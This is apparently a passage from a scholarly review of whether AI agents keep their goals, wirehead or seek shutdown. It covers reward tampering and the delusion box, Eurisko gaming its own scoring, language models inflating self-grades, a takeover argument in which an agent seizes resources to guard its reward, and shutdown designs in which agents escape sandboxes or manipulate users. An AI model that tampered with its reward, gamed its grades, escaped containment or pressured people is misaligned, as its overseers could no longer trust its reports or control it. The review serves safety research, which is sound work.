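Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, concedes that a superintelligent system could reflect on its goals and would act on any goal it had revised, though he is unsure how often it would reflect. He disputes only that reflection would often lead to revision. He argues that a paperclip maximiser that considered protecting ecosystems instead would judge the change by its present goal, and so would nearly always keep that goal.

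Like Miller and colleagues, Häggström allows an exception for agents under pressure. In his example, a more powerful system orders a paperclip maximiser to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, the other system will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the other system will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Häggström adds that the example seems to fail for an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial account of rational choice that its proponents designed partly to resist blackmail.

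He also denies that a system must be missing something if it never comes to believe that killing people is bad. Greater intelligence makes some false beliefs harder to reach, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. For a system that cares only about winning games of Go, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins". If killing everyone would not change its number of wins, it would correctly conclude that doing so was not bad in that sense.

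When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser could not recognise a worthier goal and switch to it, Häggström answered that such a system would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. He himself points out that this reply assumes stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is trying to defend. He accepts that reflection would overturn the paperclip goal if three contested philosophical claims were all true in the right form: that there are objective moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels it to act on them. He is sceptical that all three hold but gives the combination some probability.

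Häggström's reply also works best for an agent that knows exactly what it wants. He suggests that people change their goals so readily partly because they don't know this, and try one aim after another until something feels right. Language-model agents may be similar, because nobody writes a final goal into them and training leaves them with tendencies spread across a very large number of parameters.

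Developers also train these agents to ask what a subtask is for, because an agent that misunderstands the purpose of a step often does that step badly. An agent that has asked why it is running a test, and why the user wants the bug fixed, could go on to ask why it follows the user at all. It would have no clear goal by which to judge the answer. It might conclude that it cares about being helpful, being honest or finishing tasks, and all of these could fit its past behaviour equally well. The agent would think it had discovered what it had wanted all along, while its designers would think its goal had changed.

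An agent's goals may not change or lose their meaning easily. People, for instance, stay thirsty even if they decide they don't want to be. Training on long tasks also discourages an agent from abandoning its assigned goal, because doing so makes it fail the task and score badly. But this pressure weakens once the agent stops abandoning its goal, so the agent may learn to keep to it only just well enough for the situations it encountered in training.

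Tegmark thinks that self-understanding could have a more radical effect. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, yet people who understand this still use contraceptives and feel no loyalty to the genetic goal. An AI system that understood itself well enough might find its programmed goal just as banal and look for loopholes. But on Tegmark's own account, people have only ever felt loyal to preferences such as the desire for sex. Contraception therefore shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another, which is a problem with how goals form. It does not show anyone reasoning their way out of a goal they held, which weakens the comparison.

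These arguments do not show that reflection is likely to produce an empty goal. Müller and Cannon's comparison with human ethics suggests that a reflective system might drop a pointless goal for a better one, which gives some reason to doubt that it would keep holding a reward counter at its maximum. Häggström gives no such reason, because in his argument an agent has the same reason to keep a degenerate goal as any other.

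### From a lost goal to a shutdown

An agent can lose its goal without adopting the goal of shutting down. If it values every outcome at 0.25, as in the failed translation above, it values shutting down and continuing equally. Its behavior then depends on design details that had never mattered before. A program that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list might repeat that action forever. If the designers had also given it a small penalty for every step, stopping at once would become the best choice, as in the *DERAIL* task.

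It is also unclear what an agent would do after finishing its goal. Miller and colleagues mention that an agent might abandon its original goal because it had satisfied it completely, though they note some doubt about whether this is possible. An agent with other goals would turn to those. One with nothing left to do might switch itself off, but it might equally keep checking that the work was done. Häggström also raises the possibility that a system's goal might never stop changing. Such a system would be useless for long projects, but it might never choose to stop.

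The short story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper describes an AI system that considers destroying itself. The system began by caring only about paperclips and later rewrote its goal to include human welfare. It now worries that its earlier self planted a hidden mechanism to change it back, and it considers self-destruction only because it cares so much about its present goal. Suppose it values keeping its new goal at 100, reverting at −1,000, and its own destruction at zero. Destroying itself would then be the better choice if the chance of reverting were above about 9 per cent. In the story, the system judges the risk too low and carries on.

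## The view that capable systems will take the easiest reward

An agent can keep the same goal and still stop doing anything useful. If its goal is a high reward, it may take over the reward signal, which is called wireheading. The term goes back to experiments in the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave them a lever that stimulated an area involved in reward. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) describes how the rats pressed the lever without rest, ignored food and water, and died early.

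Yampolskiy also retells the story of Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to make discoveries by rewriting its own rules. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making a useful discovery, and it avoided errors by doing nothing. In another case, a rule searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, so it seemed to deserve credit for every success. Lenat solved this by moving the scoring code out of the program's reach.

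In its overnight failure, Eurisko adopted a degenerate goal and caused itself to stop. But it was a very simple program, and people worry about wireheading mainly in systems that understand where their reward comes from.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical "delusion box" that everything an agent observes passes through. At each step the agent acts in the world and also writes a program for the box, which can replace any observation with a different one. The box represents any way an agent might interfere with its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward.

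They consider four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Each agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, but what counts as utility differs between agents.

The reinforcement-learning agent values the number in its reward channel, so it programs the box to show the maximum, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

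P > 1 / (2 − r)

The agent has to be 67 per cent sure of the box if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and 91 per cent sure if it earns 0.9. An agent that is doing well therefore takes longer to switch, but it can become nearly certain by exploring.

The goal-seeking agent gets its utility when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and every step of delay halves that utility. If faking the right observations with the box would take 3 steps and earning them honestly would take 10, the agent would try the box even if it thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that the box existed. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to show something predictable, such as endless zeros.

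Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It seeks observations that rule out as many theories about its environment as possible, and the box can show only what the agent has put there.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die:

| Agent | What it values | Uses the box? | What it does when it can die |
|---|---|---|---|
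| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Yes | Acts as if survival were its only aim |
| Goal-seeking | Seeing its goal reached | Yes | May find a safe place before using the box, or may pursue the goal honestly |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Yes | Protects itself, but cannot see danger while using the box |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that teach it something | Not consistently | Protects itself so that it can keep learning |

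The first result comes from a simplified case in which any change to the reinforcement-learning agent's code turns it into a "simpleton" that receives zero reward from then on. As long as the agent's code is intact, the box gives it a reward of 1 at every step, so maximising reward is the same as staying intact. The agent can also keep watching for threats, because it fakes only the reward and leaves its other observations unchanged.

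This agent has a degenerate goal but a strong reason not to end its own operation. Ring and Orseau call their results arguments, not theorems, and their agents are far simpler than anything a company would deploy. Ring and Orseau also suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, but such an agent would be of little use to a company that wants its complaints answered.

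### The Lebowski argument

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach predicted wireheading in a tongue-in-cheek tweet. His "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, states that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Bach did not prove this, and the idea is older than his tweet. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* quotes Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which clever machines compare doing a task with getting out of it and choose whichever is easier. Some of them pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

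The argument starts with a system whose final goal is a high reward and which is capable enough to find every practical way of raising it, including interfering with the reward signal. If its task is to cure a disease, interfering will probably be quicker and more likely to succeed than finding a cure, so the system interferes. The same reasoning applies to harmful tasks. Turning the Earth into paperclips is much harder than editing a paperclip counter, so a superintelligent system with a badly chosen reward would end up idle instead of destroying anything.

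The word "harder" is misleading, because an agent that maximises reward does not try to minimise effort. If honest work gives it a 90 per cent chance of full reward and tampering gives it a 99 per cent chance, it will tamper even if tampering takes more effort. It also has no reason to stop working afterwards if further work would make the reward more secure.

The argument also assumes that the system's final goal is reward. A designer might be able to give it a different goal, or training might never make reward its goal.

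### Giving the agent a goal about the world

Omohundro's chess robot has no reason to edit its count of wins if it values winning real games. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) shows how a designer might build such an agent. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the state of that model rather than directly from its observations.

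His first example has three switches that change in a regular pattern, except that one has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step. The agent can see two switches and scores a point for correctly guessing the position of the third. It can also use a delusion box to make the two visible switches appear in any position.

A fake observation doesn't help this agent, because its utility depends on the hidden switch. While it watches the real switches, it can work out the hidden one exactly from what it saw a step earlier. If it blinds itself for one step, its next guess is only 99 per cent reliable. The longer it stays blind, the closer its guesses get to chance, so it doesn't use the box.

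Hibbard gives worked examples but no proof that covers all such agents. If the environment were perfectly predictable, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by blinding itself. The designer also has to describe the goal before knowing what model the agent will learn, and the agent may fail if nothing in the model fits the description. An agent that changes models later faces a similar problem, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. In a shorter defence, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but points out that inaccurate models cause simpler and more urgent problems than wireheading, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

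A defender of the Lebowski argument could object that this reassurance implies AI safety is much easier than most of its researchers believe, because designers who can make a system understand what winning at chess really means should also be able to make it understand what people really want. But a system might have a firm goal about the world that is still the wrong goal, and it would pursue that goal rather than wirehead.

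An agent could also find a shortcut that its goal permits, without tampering with its reward or sensors. If it wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, it might conclude that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many, and stop.

### Why self-improving systems might still wirehead

Yampolskiy accepts that many researchers expect advanced systems to refuse to wirehead, but he considers the problem unsolved for systems that improve themselves. In a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. Yampolskiy objects that this assumes Gandhi knows what the pill does, whereas a real agent would have to predict the effects of an unlabelled pill.

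Yampolskiy argues that if an agent can judge changes to its own reward function with 99 per cent accuracy, about one change in 100 will be a mistake, and a machine making trillions of decisions per second will go wrong as soon as someone turns it on. This overstates the risk, because very few of those decisions would be about changing its reward function, and not every mistake would lead to wireheading. But errors do accumulate. If an agent makes 100 changes, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 63 per cent. The agent could reduce this risk by making fewer changes or checking them more carefully, and it would have a reason to do both if it valued its goal.

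Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might conclude that its overall purpose is to fulfil goals in general, and could then swap its assigned goal for an easier one. An agent that valued only its assigned goal would reject that swap, for the reasons Omohundro gives. The argument therefore requires the agent to value fulfilling goals as such, and Yampolskiy does not show that it would.

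His comparison with people is more useful. He thinks some people turn to drugs, which he treats as a form of wireheading, because people do not have one explicit goal. He also thinks those who are deeply committed to a cause are less likely to do so. If this is right, the most vulnerable AI systems would be those with weak or unclear goals, which might include language-model agents. But his evidence is mostly loose generalisations about people.

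Yampolskiy finds weaknesses in the technical defences too. Hiding the reward function, as Lenat did, will probably work for systems below human ability, but a superintelligent system might break in or persuade someone to help it. Resetting the function after each edit would still let an agent make one temporary edit after another. Competition might weed out agents that wirehead, but a single dominant system would have no competitors.

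### Whether reward becomes the learned goal

The agents in the delusion-box argument value reward because Ring and Orseau define them that way. Developers do not write goals into trained models this way, and *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training will probably not make reward a model's main goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward.

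He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but knowing this alone gives it no reason to press the button, because its training has never rewarded decisions based on the button. If the robot cares about clearing rubbish, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press it again.

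One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always comes with the reward. If the target in a training maze is also the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Theorems guarantee that some learning methods eventually find the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume conditions that real training does not meet, such as the agent trying every possible action. A real agent that did this would soon destroy itself.

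Turner expects capable agents to care somewhat about reward, but more about other things. His argument covers methods that adjust a model directly from its rewards without giving it a separate planning system. He had not analysed what happens when developers start from a pretrained language model, as they do with today's agents.

In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano argues that once a model understands the world well, choosing actions to get reward tends to work better than trying to complete the task. Training should then favour pursuing reward. For example, if a coding agent's tests miss some bugs, an agent that tries to write correct code might pass 92 per cent of the tests, while one that studies what the tests check might pass 95 per cent. Lukas Finnveden points out that gaps like this are common when people provide the ratings, because a model can nearly always do slightly better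 by working out what the rater will like.

The computer scientist Michael Cohen makes a related case in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He describes an agent that keeps facing unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to find out early what produces reward in the new game and then pursue it. Cohen concludes that a generally capable agent must be able to seek reward deliberately, and he expects it to try the same strategy elsewhere. *When is reward ever the optimization target* adds the objection that Turner's claim can fail even for the training methods he discusses, because training sometimes produces a model that runs a learning process of its own.

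These objections make reward-seeking more plausible, but they do not establish that reward will be the final goal. An agent that has learned to work out what a rater likes might want the rater's approval rather than the number the rating produces. It could behave badly in many ways, but it would still have to produce work that someone approved of. Much depends on how often reward and success at the task diverge during training, and on whether the agent can tell when they do.

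### Whether a wireheading agent would be harmless

Even if a system did wirehead, it might still be dangerous. Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in a 2022 paper that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably kill everyone. Cohen and Hutter summarise the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation.

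In one thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two theories, that its reward is the number on the box or that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test these by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

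The agent would then try to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people might damage the camera, and the agent could always use more energy to protect it. Raising the chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent is a small gain, but the agent has no other use for the energy. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

The agent would not gain by editing its own estimate of the danger to feel certain of being safe, though this might seem easier. It would judge the edit by its present estimate, under which the camera would be no safer than before. A less careful agent could still edit itself by accident, perhaps after noticing that its reward rises with a number in some program and failing to realise that the program is its own. It might then be unable to care about later threats.

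The argument depends on six assumptions, and Cohen applies it only to systems capable of taking over the world. The agent also has to plan over a long period, because one that cared only about its reward for the next minute would have little reason to build a fortress. Cohen puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at more than 35 per cent if people develop human-level AI, but this figure combines his own estimates of matters such as which countries would ban dangerous agents.

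If a system can tamper with its reward but cannot yet defend itself, wireheading might limit how capable it becomes. A model that finds an easy way to get full reward during training gains nothing more from becoming more capable, so it stops improving, and its developers end up with a useless system rather than a dangerous one. If safety researchers block the easy ways of tampering, training can continue until the model is clever enough to find the difficult ones, so a moderate amount of safety work could be more dangerous than very little.

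The Possibility of wireheading seems a weak reason to leave reward signals easy to tamper with. Developers want products that work, so they will try to prevent tampering whether or not safety researchers help them. They would also switch off a wireheading system that could not protect itself and try another design, perhaps within weeks, so wireheading would cause little delay unless it kept stopping each new design. It would also offer no protection against a system that could guard its reward.

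### Models that grade themselves

A language model has an unusually simple way to raise its reward if that reward is the grade it gives its own work. Africa and Ting (2026) tested this setup in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*

They first considered an agent that can always take an action that gives it the maximum reward of 1, while honest work never earns more than some lower amount, such as 0.7 per step. They proved that the agent's best policy is to manipulate the reward at every step, whatever the discount factor. In this example, an agent that takes the honest action once loses at least 0.3 in reward, even if it acts perfectly afterwards.

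The experiment used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers trained them to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model gave an answer and received a reward based on an external measure of its accuracy.
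- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer, but the grade did not affect the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward.

The last two conditions used the same grading prompt, so any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

The clearest results came from summarisation. When Llama's reward was the grade it gave itself, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting also measured grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it was not. The models were therefore badly overconfident even without an incentive, and linking the grade to the reward increased inflation by about 0.37.

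Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. Africa and Ting suggest that when a task is ambiguous, a guaranteed reward for a high grade looks better than an uncertain reward for good work. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right, so a model can learn to exaggerate its success without abandoning the task.

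Developers should therefore not let a model's grades for its own work determine its reward. In these tests, separating the grades from the reward removed the added inflation but not the overconfidence. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it. They did not test this, and larger models might either resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly.

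The experiment gives little evidence about final goals. The researchers asked the model for a grade and rewarded high ones, so training would make high grades more likely even if the model did not know a reward existed. It did not have to find the reward channel or break into anything, unlike the model in Anthropic's tampering experiment, which rewrote its scoring code. Researchers could test whether reward had become the goal by putting the trained model in an unfamiliar setting and offering it the choice in Turner's definition, between reward without the task and the task without reward. If it had learned only to write high numbers when asked for a grade, it would have no consistent preference for the reward.

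## The view that ending itself can be an agent's best option

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent protects itself because it receives a reward of 1 for every step it keeps running. If each step instead gave a negative reward, the same kind of agent could do better by stopping. The usual argument for self-preservation depends on the agent having something to gain by continuing, which is not always the case.

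Some researchers have also proposed deliberately giving agents the final goal of shutting down, hoping that an agent that became dangerous would switch itself off.

### Why death is worth nothing to AIXI

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied this question using AIXI, a theoretical reward-maximising agent. AIXI starts with every computer program that could generate an environment, and gives more weight to simpler ones. After each action it receives an observation and a reward, and shifts its weight towards the programs that predicted them well. It takes whichever action has the highest expected total reward. No real computer could carry out the whole calculation, so AIXI is only a model of an ideal agent.

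Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output at some point, and no general method can identify them all in advance. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. For example, it might assign probability 0.6 to seeing a light on and 0.3 to seeing it off. The missing 0.1 is the probability that no observation arrives. AIXI bases each action on its observations up to that point, so if the next one never arrives, it never acts again. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step.

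To value an action, the agent multiplies each possible future reward by its probability and adds the results. Death adds nothing to this sum, so its value is 0, although no designer chose that number. Martin and colleagues proved that the agent would behave the same way if death put it permanently in a state where every reward is 0. The agent therefore takes its own death into account without needing an explicit concept of death.

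Whether 0 is a good or a bad result depends on the other rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant reward r that continues forever is worth

r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = r / (1 − 0.9) = 10r

A reward of 0.5 per step is therefore worth 5 in total. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the agent receives −0.5 per step, and living is worth −5. Death is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers it.

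Two of the paper's theorems state this generally for an agent that already knows how its environment works. Suppose one of its actions leads to certain and immediate death, which has a value of 0.

- Theorem 7 says that the agent avoids this action if rewards are never negative. No action can then have a value below 0. The proof assumes that at least one action has a value other than 0, so that action's value must be positive, and the agent prefers it to death.
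- Theorem 8 says that the agent takes a fatal action if all rewards are negative. Every action that might keep it alive then has a value below 0, so certain death is the best choice available.

Theorem 7 rules out only the choice of certain death, so an agent with positive rewards may still risk dying. If staying where it is would be worth 5, it would accept a 10 per cent chance of immediate death in exchange for a reward of 1 at every later step. Those rewards are worth 10 if it survives, so the gamble is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If some rewards are positive and others negative, neither theorem applies, and the agent prefers death only if every way of continuing has a negative expected total.

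This result is surprising because subtracting the same amount from every reward does not normally change what an agent prefers. If every possible future goes on forever, the subtraction lowers each by 10 points, so their order stays the same. But death has no later steps, so the subtraction does not lower its value.

A designer can remove the effect by including death in the reward function as an explicit state, with a reward that changes along with the others:

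| Rewards | Value of living | Value of death | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.5 per step alive, 0 after death | 5 | 0 | Living |
| 1 subtracted from each reward while alive, death left out | −5 | 0 | Death |
| 1 subtracted from every reward, including the explicit death state | −5 | −10 | Living |

In the last row, the agent still loses something at every step, but it would lose twice as much by dying. Negative rewards therefore make an agent seek death only if its designers have left the value of death at 0, perhaps without noticing. The designers could also make the rewards negative by accident, for instance through a sign error like the one that once affected an OpenAI language model in training.

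### What an agent learns by surviving

AIXI does not know its environment in advance, so it has to estimate the risk of death from experience, which is misleading. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the theory that its environment is safe and the theory that every step carries a 10 per cent chance of death. The second theory is true. The probability of surviving 10 steps is 100 per cent under the safe theory and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, under the risky one, so an agent that survives them will put the probability of the safe theory at about 74 per cent. After 50 steps it will be more than 99 per cent sure that it is safe, although the next step is as dangerous as the first.

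Theorem 10 shows in general that, while an agent is alive, its belief in the true, risky environment can never rise relative to its belief in a version of that environment without the risk. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky version, and the agent can't learn from that evidence once it is dead. Theorem 11 shows that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step eventually falls to 0, however large the real chance is.

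This confidence covers only the kinds of action the agent has taken. Martin and colleagues describe AIXI as learning that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. An agent that has always stayed away from a cliff has learned nothing about jumping off it, and may still correctly believe that jumping would kill it.

The same reasoning creates a problem for an agent that wants to die. If it tries a method that works 10 per cent of the time and survives, it will become less confident that the method works at all. After several failures it might switch to another, possibly more destructive, method.

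### Agents that end the episode early

Developers usually train reinforcement-learning agents in episodes, and no rewards count after an episode ends. The end of an episode therefore has an implicit value of 0, as death does for AIXI.

Suppose an agent in a simulated maze loses 1 point per step, a penalty its developers intend to make it hurry. A prize worth 10 points is 15 steps away, and a pit that ends the episode is 2 steps away. Without discounting, reaching the prize scores 10 − 15 = −5, while falling into the pit scores −2, so an agent trained on these rewards should learn to jump into the pit. The developers could prevent this by making the prize worth more than 13 points or by subtracting more than 3 points for falling in. But these thresholds depend on the distances in the maze. If the prize were worth 14 points but were 20 steps away, the pit would again give the higher score.

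Researchers ran into this problem in imitation learning, where a second network, the discriminator, rates how well an agent copies an expert. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that common versions of this method implicitly gave a reward of 0 to everything after the end of an episode. This encouraged agents to finish early when the reward formula produced only negative values, and to move in circles without ever finishing when it produced only positive ones.

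To show how strong this bias could be, they made the discriminator give every action the same rating. The agent then received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. It still learned to control a simulated hopping robot well enough to reach about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright kept the episode going.

A formula that can produce both positive and negative rewards does not always solve the problem. Early in training, the discriminator can easily distinguish the unskilled agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that at this stage agents commonly learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. Their solution was to also learn a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode, based on whether the expert ended up there too. This serves much the same purpose as the explicit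 death state in the theory.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, which calls the tendency to finish early termination bias, tested this solution on tasks that could end in more than one way. In one task, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded:

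| Task | Negative rewards only | Kostrikov and colleagues' method | Positive and negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the red door out of four | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| Open the red door, then the blue one | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| Reach the goal without touching lava | 85% | 76% | 97% |

With four doors, the 2018 method did about as well as opening a door at random. Learning that experts end their episodes doesn't help an agent much if it cannot distinguish a successful ending from a failed one. But *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* used its own version of the method and only three training runs per result, and success rates varied widely. The formula with both kinds of reward did best in these tests, which all required the agent to reach an end. Kostrikov and colleagues had found problems with that formula, but mainly in tasks where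 the agent has to stay alive, such as hopping.

It is hard to say how common such incentives would be in more capable systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses an argument by Alex Turner and colleagues which, like Krakovna and Kramar's, implies that few of the possible reward functions would encourage shutdown.

But developers choose reward functions deliberately, and they often penalize an agent for each step because they want it to work quickly. If a task is too hard or too slow to be worth those penalties, and ending the run carries no penalty, stopping becomes the agent's best choice. Developers can find this incentive fairly easily in a simple environment, because they can see the agent stop. It could be harder to find in a system that works for days and only occasionally meets an impossible task.

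### Agents designed to seek shutdown

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent whose best option was to end itself would do so once it was capable enough to find a way, instead of improving itself until nobody could control it. They recognised that such an agent would also be dangerous unless it had a safe way to end itself.

The drawback is that an agent that can shut down immediately does no work. For this reason, *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes the agent with negative rewards as fairly safe but not very useful.

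In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an agent whose only final goal is its own shutdown. They try to make it useful by placing it in what they call an unfriendly environment, where an obstacle keeps it from shutting down. For example, its designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe protected by a cryptographic code and offer the agent access in return for completing tasks. As long as it cannot break the code, its best option is to do the work. If it learns to hack, it will open the safe and shut down, and the designers will learn that it has become more capable than they wanted.

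Designers can choose an obstacle that matches whichever ability worries them. If they do not want an agent to use the internet, they can put the instructions for shutting down on a website. If they worry that it will learn to disobey, they can give it the goal of shutting down and order it not to shut down.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is also easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. A designer could define it as the agent's computing power use falling below some threshold, and could train the agent by rewarding it for pressing a shutdown button.

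They also expect a shutdown-seeking agent to have less reason to accumulate resources. An agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain it has made them. Even at 99.999 per cent confidence, it could use more resources to make extra paperclips or check the ones it has, much as the agent in Cohen's thought experiment keeps using more energy to guard its camera. An agent that has shut down cannot do any of this. A shutdown-seeking agent is also unlikely to believe wrongly that it has shut down, because it must be running to think at all.

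This approach differs from the usual statement of the problem. Thornley (*The shutdown problem*, 2024) asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button but don't try to prevent or cause the press. Goldstein and Robinson accept an agent that tries to cause its shutdown. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown from his version of the problem, because he does not assume it would be bad for an agent to encourage people to stop it when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

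### Conitzer's nested sandboxes

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the proposal further. The agent's primary goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal is to do useful work if it cannot shut down. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers that restrict what software can reach.

The designers make the inner sandbox weak enough that an agent with any worrying ability can break out. They make the outer sandbox as strong as possible and place a simple, fast and reliable shutdown button between the two. An ordinary agent stays in the inner sandbox and answers questions or does other work through a restricted connection to the outside. A more capable agent breaks out, finds the button and presses it before it has a reason to attack the outer sandbox.

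The designers need a separate way out for each ability they consider dangerous. Conitzer suggests a public website that releases the agent or shuts it down as soon as anyone visits it. An agent could trigger it by gaining unrestricted internet access or by persuading a person to visit. Designers worried about manipulation could also set puzzles about what other people believe and intend. Solving these should be easier than manipulating a real person.

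The wording of the goal matters because an agent that wants only to press the button might disable it first so that it can keep pressing it, while one that wants only to shut down might choose a more destructive method than the button. Conitzer therefore suggests giving the agent the goal of shutting down by pressing the button. Designers could also tell the agent to do this quickly and with as little effect on the world as possible, though a small effect is hard to define precisely.

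He gives an informal proof that the design would prevent developers from ever creating a dangerous system. The proof represents each system by a list of its capabilities. For every dangerous level of capability, there must be a lower level for which these assumptions hold:

- A system at or above the lower level can break out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test some system between the lower level and the dangerous one before they try anything stronger.
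- That system will immediately break out and press the button.
- The developers will then stop building stronger systems.

If developers created a dangerous system, they must have tested a weaker one first. The weaker system would have escaped and pressed the button, and the developers would then have stopped, so the dangerous system could not exist.

The proof is useful mainly because it makes the assumptions explicit. Suppose persuasion becomes dangerous at level 8 and level 5 is enough to leave the inner sandbox. If one model is at level 4 and the next is at level 9, nobody tests a model that can leave the sandbox but is not yet dangerously persuasive. The proof also fails if designers forget to provide a way out for some dangerous ability, or if a system can press the button but decides to wait. Conitzer acknowledges that the assumptions are strong.

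### Harmful ways to shut down

An agent that wants to shut down has no reason to care what else it destroys. Goldstein and Robinson note that an agent with access to a bomb might use it on itself and kill many people. An agent that regarded every copy of itself as part of itself might try to destroy them all. Conitzer adds that an agent might first create other powerful systems to make sure its shutdown succeeded.

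Goldstein and Robinson reply that an agent with an easy way to shut down would take a serious risk by attacking people first, because they might stop it and prevent it from trying again. People who noticed the attack could also let it shut down. This is a good reason for the agent to press a shutdown button it can already reach. The argument is weaker if the button is out of reach, because the agent may then see people as the main obstacle.

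Nate Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that an agent in that position might threaten or manipulate people into switching it off. An agent that is supposed to draw cute animals might draw disturbing ones until its users gave up and switched it off. Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding with a slow shutdown that first reduces the agent's computing power until it can do very little. Behaving badly would then be a less effective way for the agent to reach shutdown than doing its work. This might work for disturbing pictures, but developers could hardly insist on a slow shutdown for an agent that was threatening real harm.

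### Delay, wasted effort and dependence

An agent might also delay its shutdown. It could spend months arranging the world so that its plan was certain to succeed, and do damage in the meantime. Conitzer points out that training could also cause such a delay. A model trained always to complete every objective might postpone its primary goal until it had finished the secondary one as well as possible, even if instructed to shut down quickly.

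Another agent might spend all its time trying to escape and never do any useful work. Conitzer thinks designers can avoid this by making it clear to the agent, once it has tried briefly, that further effort is not worthwhile. Suppose shutting down is worth 100 points more to the agent than continuing, and an hour of useful work is worth 1 point. An hour spent trying to escape is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of success. But if the agent always puts shutdown ahead of work, even a tiny chance of success gives it a reason to keep trying.

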